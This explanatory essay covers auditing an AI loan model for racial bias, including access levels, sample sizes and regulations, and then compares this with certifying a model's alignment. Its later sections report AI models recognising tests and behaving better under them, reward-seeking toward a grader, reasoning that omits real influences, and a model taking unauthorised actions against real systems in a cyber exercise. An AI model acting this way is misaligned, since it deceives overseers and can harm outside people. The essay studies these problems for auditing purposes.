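Suppose the lender replaces Income-only with the model that uses repayment histories, and wants to tell applicants and regulators that the new model is fair. They have little reason to trust the lender's own claim, so the lender hires an outside auditor. What she can establish depends on how much of the model she can see.

### Queries, reasoning and weights

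With *query access*, also called black-box access, the auditor can send files to the model and read its decisions. This is enough for matched-pair tests, and if the lender also hands over its past decisions, she can compare approval rates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because queries provide evidence about the system itself. Without them, the auditor has to rely on the company's documents. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that companies write the disclosures the EU's AI Act requires, and that an auditor with only query access can't verify those disclosures independently.

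The influential paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. An auditor can show that a model fails by finding a file on which it does, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that it never will. Queries also test the system only as a whole. If the lender's software deletes names before the model reads a file, swapping names will change nothing, and the auditor won't know whether the model would have ignored them.

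If she can also read the model's reasoning, she can compare what it cites with what changed the decision. She can also use it to choose what to test. If it keeps mentioning applicants' neighbourhoods, for example, she should vary the postcode. Reasoning that cites race as a ground for denial is good evidence that the model takes race into account, but reasoning that never mentions race is only weak evidence that it doesn't, as Unspoken shows.

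With access to the model's *weights* (roughly, its parameters), an auditor can read activations, run probes, and erase or steer a representation. She can also retrain the model to see what it would easily learn to do. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of sample conversations. The same argument supports the strict standard for race, although a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. For a lender, the weights are useful mainly because the auditor can erase the model's representation of race and count the decisions that change.

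Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Weights alone may not reveal the source of a preference such as the one for slow speakers in Kelly-Lyth's example.

Few outside auditors can examine a model's internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders who examine the most advanced models can often only query them, and the developer decides whether they can do even that.

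### What does deeper access add?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' access, number of queries and computing power to measure how valuable access is compared with the other two.

In the first experiment, the artificial auditors estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups for each of 1,650 small classifiers built for the experiment. Among the larger auditors, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to calculate it.

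The finding is useful to a regulator with a limited budget, but it covers only the group version of behavioural parity. The experiment did not test whether group membership caused the gap, which is the difference between Income-only and Unspoken. The classifiers also had five inputs, far fewer than the facts in a loan file.

In the second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect this, and her AUROC stayed at 0.50 however many queries she made. Seeing the raw score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and seeing all the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. The lender's auditor might therefore need internal access more to check that the answers she gets are real than to measure a gap.

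The third experiment tested whether auditors could tell when language models were lying. Auditors given one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than those given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.92 against 0.90). But when Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped auditors on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. A lie detector that works in the laboratory may therefore be little help in checking a loan model's explanations.

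### How many matched pairs are enough?

Each matched pair has three possible results. Score it +1 if only the White-named applicant gets the loan, −1 if only the Black-named applicant does, and 0 if both get the same decision. The gap in approval rates is the average score. If a share d of the pairs get different decisions and the gap is small, the variance of a single score is about d. With n pairs, the 95% margin of error is then

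1.96 × √(d/n).

Suppose 5% of pairs get different decisions and the auditor wants to know the gap to within one percentage point. She needs

n = 0.05 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 1,921 pairs.

Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs. She also needs more pairs if the model's decisions change more often. If 15% of pairs get different decisions, as with Llama-3.1-8B in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, a one-point margin takes about 5,800 pairs, three times the original number. Pairing still saves a great deal of work, because getting the same margin by comparing two unrelated groups of applicants with approval rates of about 27% would take roughly 15,100 files in each group.

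With 1,921 pairs, her margin of error is one point, but a true gap of exactly one point would be statistically significant only about half the time. She would need about 3,900 pairs to raise that chance to 80%.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If she makes all 1,921 pairs from 15 pairs of names, one odd pair of names will affect about 128 results, and the true margin of error could be wider than the formula gives.

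Finally, the calculation covers a single context. Gemma-3-12B looked fair in hiring until the prompt described an employer, so a lender would need to test each combination of prompt and loan type separately. Ten combinations would require about 19,000 pairs. Choosing the right contexts is harder than paying for the tests. Morla and colleagues made about 2,000 decisions per model for under ten dollars, which suggests that one context would cost around 20 dollars.

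### What the rules require

Most American bills on discrimination by AI would regulate outputs. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, surveyed 75 federal and state bills and found that more than 80% took this approach, for example by requiring companies to test, report or adjust a system's results. The rules governments have adopted are more varied.

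New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an audit of outputs. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.71, the same as Income-only's, and keep using the tool without breaking this law. A tool that behaved like Cancelling would get the highest possible ratio, 1, for every group.

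Compliance has been hard to measure. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues looked for audit reports from 391 employers and found them for only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the city had found one.

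Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before this main duty took effect, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law that drops it, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law also drops the requirement that companies carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

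The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is mostly about explanations. Companies must explain the model's role when it contributes to a bad outcome, let people correct false data and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, but companies don't have to disclose weights or other trade secrets. The law doesn't require a bias audit, but developers must keep records of model versions for three years, which would help an auditor identify which model made a decision. Complying with the law is no defence to a discrimination claim.

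Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time employee for the extra work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) says that as of 20 November it was still due to start on 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They generally let people opt out or appeal to a human, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job. The tools must work and not unlawfully discriminate, which gives employers a reason to test outputs.

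The EU's AI Act focuses on how a company builds its system. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Providers of hiring and credit systems generally certify their own compliance, with no outside auditor. A regulator can demand the training data, and also the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. The Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, and Goodwin reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation.

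The US government's procurement rules use "unbiased" in a different sense. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 told agencies to write these principles into contracts and ask vendors for documentation. The order discourages agencies from requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

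Neutrality in this sense depends on what the developer intended, so a model that had accidentally learned to mark down Black applicants might count as neutral. A developer that had deliberately trained the model to stop doing so might have to show that the correction wasn't ideological.

| Rule | What it examines | Independent audit required? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race | Yes, every year | Enforcement began July 2023 |
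| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Explanations, corrections and human review | No | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data, documentation and testing | Generally not for hiring or credit | Political agreement on delay, May 2026 |
| US federal procurement | Truthfulness and developers' ideological intentions | No | Order July 2025, guidance December 2025 |

None of these rules makes companies check whether a model's activations encode race.

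### Checking the inputs

In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2021), Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace propose examining what goes into a model. Under their input accountability test, an employer first names the quality it legitimately wants, such as the strength to do a warehouse job. It then takes an input that the model uses to predict strength, such as height, and separates out the part that strength explains:

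height = a + b × strength + remainder.

If the remainder still correlates with sex, height fails the test. For example, if women are shorter than equally strong men, a model that rewards height penalises strong women for something unrelated to the job.

The test builds on an old question in employment law, whether a hiring tool measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it couldn't show was related to the job. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that disparate-impact law gives employers a reason to check their AI tools for the same fault.

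An auditor can run the input test without access to the weights, but she needs data on the quality the employer or lender wants. For a lender that quality is repayment, which it observes only for people it approved. Language models take words as inputs, so she would also have to turn the text into features, such as the formal tone that Arcuschin and colleagues found some loan models favoured, and she could miss the one that mattered. With enough data, almost every input will also show some leftover correlation with race, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

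### Adding internal tests

Tripathy and Buckmann propose auditing internal representations as well as outputs. This makes most sense for models that infer race from the whole file, because swapping names may not reveal that inference. An auditor with access to the model's weights should therefore run both matched-pair and erasure tests on the lender's files.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) envisages a private market built on tests of models' internals. Developers would design models with separable parts and keep logs that cannot be altered, linking each decision to the parts that produced it. Certifiers would repeat standard interventions on every new version, and insurers would assess how the important parts might fail. Buyers would write these requirements into their contracts. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation,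 2025) suggests that government could help by standardising what developers disclose about their models' internals, and by offering tax credits or procurement preferences for models that people understand better.

Insurance is the most promising part of this idea, because an insurer that had to pay when a certified model discriminated would want tests that worked. But the tests aren't reliable enough yet to support a market. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "explanation theater", meaning accounts of a model that sound convincing but fail under scrutiny, and cite research suggesting that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an internal pattern that researchers labelled "word starts with the letter S". It responded to "store" and "stair" but very often didn't respond to "short". A pattern labelled "Black applicant"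 could miss some Black applicants in the same way, and a certifier who monitored only that pattern wouldn't notice.

### Cost, secrecy and disputed results

Internal tests need specialists, whose time costs far more than the queries used to test outputs. Businesses already object to the cost of lighter rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs and asks for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules appear. A small lender could reasonably raise the same objections to an erasure test. This is a reason to require internal tests only for widely used models, whose developers can spread the cost.

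Developers also worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run internal tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors already work on site at nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contract. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to control auditors' access but a weak reason to refuse it. It is harder to arrange an audit when a lender rents its model, because the lender has no access to the model's internals to give. The developer would have to run the internal tests on the lender's own files and prompts, since results from other files might not apply to them.

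Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle whether a model passes. New York sets no threshold, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and Upstart and its monitor never agreed on when two models were equally accurate. Nobody has established how many changed decisions are acceptable after an auditor erases race. The auditor can avoid some of the argument by reporting the gap with its margin of error and letting the regulator decide how large a gap is acceptable.

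Her choice of method can also change the result, as Young found when scoring the same responses in two ways. The auditor should therefore fix her method before she sees any results, and publish both the method and the access she had. Sometimes she won't know which group people belong to, which Chien and colleagues list among the main problems in legal investigations of algorithms. The lender's files don't state race, so an auditor who compares approval rates may have to guess it from names and addresses, and her mistakes will affect the measured gap. Matched pairs avoid this problem because she chooses the names herself.

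### When developers optimise for the test

Once a certificate is worth money, developers have a reason to train models to pass the test. A developer could pass a name-swap test by deleting names, while the model still inferred race from colleges and postcodes. It could equalise selection rates by rewarding long hair, or pass a linear-probe test by storing race in a nonlinear form. Training against explanations that mention race might produce another Unspoken. In each case the audit result would improve, but some applicants would still lose out because of their race, their sex or an irrelevant trait.

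A dishonest developer could go further and treat the auditor differently from real applicants. Volkswagen did this with software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* overlooks this danger when it describes query results as guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice.

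The lender's auditor can run a similar road test. She can draw a random sample of real decisions from the lender's records, rerun those files through the model she audited and check that the answers match, allowing for random variation if the model doesn't always give the same answer. She can also keep her test files secret and build new ones for every audit from the lender's real applications. A model that treats applicants unfairly is less likely to pass a test that closely resembles ordinary use.

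### What could a certificate claim?

If an auditor certifies a model only as "unbiased", nobody can prove her wrong. She should make narrower claims and name the model version, the prompts and the kinds of applicant she tested.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates differ by no more than a stated amount | Real decisions, with each applicant's group known or estimated | Decision records | A larger gap among later applicants |
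| Changing the name shifts approval rates by no more than a stated amount | About 1,900 pairs per context for a one-point margin, if 5% of pairs differ | Queries | A larger gap in any context the certificate covers |
| Inputs don't stand in for race beyond what predicts repayment | Input accountability test on each input | Input data and repayment records | A leftover correlation with race above the agreed limit |
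| Stated reasons include the main influences on decisions | Changes to both cited and uncited features, repeated to allow for chance | Queries and full reasoning | An uncited feature that regularly changes decisions |
| The model doesn't use race in these decisions | Matched pairs that vary many signs of race, plus erasure compared with random directions | Queries and weights | Decisions that change consistently with race and not with random edits |
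| The model doesn't encode race | Linear and nonlinear probes; failure to find race is never proof | Weights and files with known race | Any probe that predicts race better than chance on new files |
| The lender uses the model that the auditor tested | Version records and a rerun of randomly chosen real decisions | Decision records and queries | Mismatches that random variation can't explain |

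## Does the same choice arise in certifying that a model is aligned?

The lender's auditor would certify how one model treats applicants for one kind of loan. Companies that build general-purpose models want to show that their models have a much broader property, *alignment*. A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model pursues a different goal, but it may still do everything they ask as long as doing so serves that goal.

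The three standards carry over fairly directly:

| Standard | A fair loan model | An aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Treats groups and matched applicants equally | Behaves as developers and users intend in tests |
| Stated reasons | Names what changed the decision | Gives the real grounds for its actions in its reasoning |
| Internals | Doesn't encode race, or doesn't use it | Shows no sign of deception or a hidden goal |

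### Hiring bias as a test case

Many researchers hope to catch misaligned models by reading their chains of thought. Karvonen argues that the hiring study he ran with Marks should worry them. He considers tests with planted hints contrived, and points out that models often mention the hints, which suggests that little discourages them from doing so. A model's chain of thought might readily include a professor's opinion that swayed its answer but omit an influence that training discourages it from stating.

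In the hiring study, nobody deliberately introduced the bias. Karvonen believes that developers had already put substantial effort into reducing racial and gender bias, much as they would with a dangerous tendency. Yet he and Marks examined over 1,000 responses and found none that acknowledged the bias.

Critics have replied that developers may not have wanted to remove this bias. A company that fears headlines about discrimination against Black candidates might prefer its model to err in the other direction and not mention it. The critic who suggested this didn't think it had happened. But if companies have little incentive to correct a bias, its survival is weak evidence that a tendency they were determined to remove would survive too.

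The objection concerns developers. It doesn't help the employer, who in one version of the prompt told the models not to favour any group and still got biased recommendations. A developer's intentions can therefore differ from a user's, and anyone certifying a model as aligned would have to state whose intentions the certificate covers.

Another suggestion is that a model given Meta's name imitates how it would expect a screening system there to behave. Karvonen finds this plausible, although he couldn't explain why limiting interviews to the top 10% of candidates also often increased the bias, for example from about 2 points to 10. A bias that comes from imitation isn't a hidden goal, so the study is better evidence of unfaithful reasoning than of misaligned goals.

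It is also most informative about misbehaviour that takes no planning. A model may have to write out a long and complicated plan in its chain of thought, where someone could read it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised the related worry that a model might reason in misaligned ways by something like instinct and that evaluations would miss it. A model's reasoning can also omit preferences that were deliberately trained into it. Arditi and colleagues trained models to approve every Canadian loan applicant, and the models' reasoning didn't mention this.

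### Models that recognise the test

A model that detects a fairness test could look fairer than it is. This kind of distortion has already occurred in alignment testing. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

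As with Gemma, this steering result is informative only if random directions of the same length have less effect. The subtraction also removed only part of the problem, so the rate outside tests could be even higher. Either way, the original 0% was not a reliable measure of alignment.

Some models misbehave even in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push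 Malicious Code* (2026). Their training may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising an evaluation, and we would expect good behaviour in the test in both cases.

Test recognition was also the main point of disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A lender's auditor who checks real decisions as well as invented files also relies on evidence from actual use.

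By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company makes its case through a chain of claims, which include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

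Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and considered the report's evidence far too weak to confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's report. The company could veto their review, but they say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

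Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm, but a poor basis for certifying alignment. An auditor might pass Unspoken because the lender lets it decide only on very small loans. She would be right that it couldn't do much damage, but she would have learned nothing about whether it was fair, and her conclusion would no longer hold once the lender let it decide on mortgages. Similarly, an assessment based on limited capability no longer holds when a stronger model arrives.

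### Pursuing the grade

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to pursue whatever it infers the grader rewards, even if its developers intended something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking*. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

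A reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. They would behave differently when the grader made a mistake, and perhaps when nobody was grading them, whereas the loan models Plain and Forked give the same output for every possible file.

To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues ran something like a matched-pair test, except that they varied what the model had learned about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained both further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to a loop in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

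grader gap = comprehension rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − comprehension rate when the grader prefers loops.

Suppose the two rates are 70% and 20%. The gap is 50 points, and the model mostly follows the grader's preference. If it followed the users' preference to the same extent, the rates would be 20% and 70%, and the gap would be −50 points. A model that ignored both preferences would score about zero. The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict, because a model that had learned only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, or write more of them because the documents mentioned them so often.

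Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed close to zero when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership.

The effect also appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. A late version's honesty depended far more on what the documents implied about the grader than an early version's did. A good score on such a test could show only that the model inferred that the grader rewarded honesty.

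The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. The trained model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which party each model favoured.

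This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, although it doesn't show how much of the tendency would remain after safety training. A certifier could use the method without relying on the model's stated reasons, but she would have to retrain copies of the model and could test only for goals she already suspected.

### Turning activations into text

An auditor with access to the model's activations can look for hidden influences more directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models for this purpose. The first describes a set of activations in ordinary English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits something important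 tends to score badly.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model apparently recognised a test without saying so. AI agents also investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions also revealed traits such as a user's gender when the model could infer them from context, so a fairness auditor who hadn't planned to look for sex might still discover that a loan model encodes it.

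The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. An auditor would have to do the same to avoid replacing one unreliable account of the model's reasons with another.

Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He says Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly at a complete account of how neural networks work, but now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support Anthropic's monitoring of models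 in use, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

A monitor can still be useful, because people can investigate whatever it flags. Certification is more demanding, because a certifier would have to rely on the absence of flags.

### Why race is easier to test for

Karvonen and Marks knew exactly which traits the hiring models should ignore and could produce as many examples as they liked by changing names. Karvonen acknowledges that many other uses of these methods lack this clarity.

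*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) states that most tools for detecting a pattern inside a model need either labelled examples or a ready-made dictionary of patterns. An auditor can label files by the applicant's race, but has no activations labelled "secretly pursuing another goal" unless somebody plants such a goal in a model. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

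She also lacks a clear counterfactual. Matched pairs provide one for race, but editing a prompt won't show her what the same model would do with a different goal. Højmark and colleagues needed two rounds of training to create a counterfactual for one goal. The automated search that Arcuschin and colleagues ran on loan files can't provide the missing counterfactual, because it takes the factors it tests from the files, and a hidden goal need not correspond to anything there.

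Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself might help. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in a model before and after retraining, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method could reveal a goal introduced late in training, but not one that was there from the start.

### Averages and rare failures

In hiring, a gap of one or two percentage points can affect thousands of people, so auditors design their tests to measure averages precisely. They can treat a few unexplained reversals as noise, such as the 1.5% of mortgage pairs in which Gemma's decision changed with the name. But if, in 1.5% of cases, a model running a company's computer systems did something its users would have forbidden, its average behavior would not reassure anyone.

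Rare failures also need far more tests. If a model fails with probability p on each task, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n.

The fairness auditor needed about 1,921 pairs to measure a racial gap to within one percentage point. If a model passed the same number of alignment tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/1,921, or 0.16%. At a million tasks a day, that could mean about 1,560 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. These figures hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

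Searching past records avoids that last assumption only if the records come from real use, and the search can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly by machine, and found no others as serious.

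Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, because the first stage of the search passed on only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. In many of the others, the model may never have had the opportunity to do anything similar. In the British exercise, where internet access was on throughout, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of runs, so context matters here at least as much as it did in hiring.

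### Recognising deception without deceiving

If the lender also uses a model to check applications for fraud, that model has to represent deception in some form to recognise a forged payslip. Banning any trace of deception from a model's activations would therefore exclude models that do this job well, just as banning representations of race would hamper a model that screens messages for racial abuse. Shone and Dunlap found neurons in open models that respond to harmful text, and these generally detected it better than a keyword search. Finding a harmful concept inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model will act on it.

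For race, an auditor can use the lenient standard, because a representation of race that changes who gets a loan is normally grounds for complaint. But the fraud model's representation of deception *should* affect its decisions, and erasing it would make the model worse at detecting fraud. The auditor needs to know whose deception the model is representing and how it uses that information. A probe trained to separate honest statements from dishonest ones may not show this, because it could respond both when a model is detecting a lie and when it is preparing one.

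Showing that a model lacks hazardous knowledge is no easier than showing that it lacks information about race. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

### Claims precise enough to check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that much of the discussion about verifying AI companies' safety claims is premature. She argues that the companies' claims about whether humans could lose control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She would rather have outside investigators test specific hypotheses and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

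A fairness auditor can already make claims that others could refute, such as a limit on how much changing an applicant's name shifts approval rates. An alignment auditor could similarly state a limit on the grader gap for a named model and set of tasks. This would be useful, but it would cover only one suspected goal, and the model could stay within the limit while pursuing a different one.
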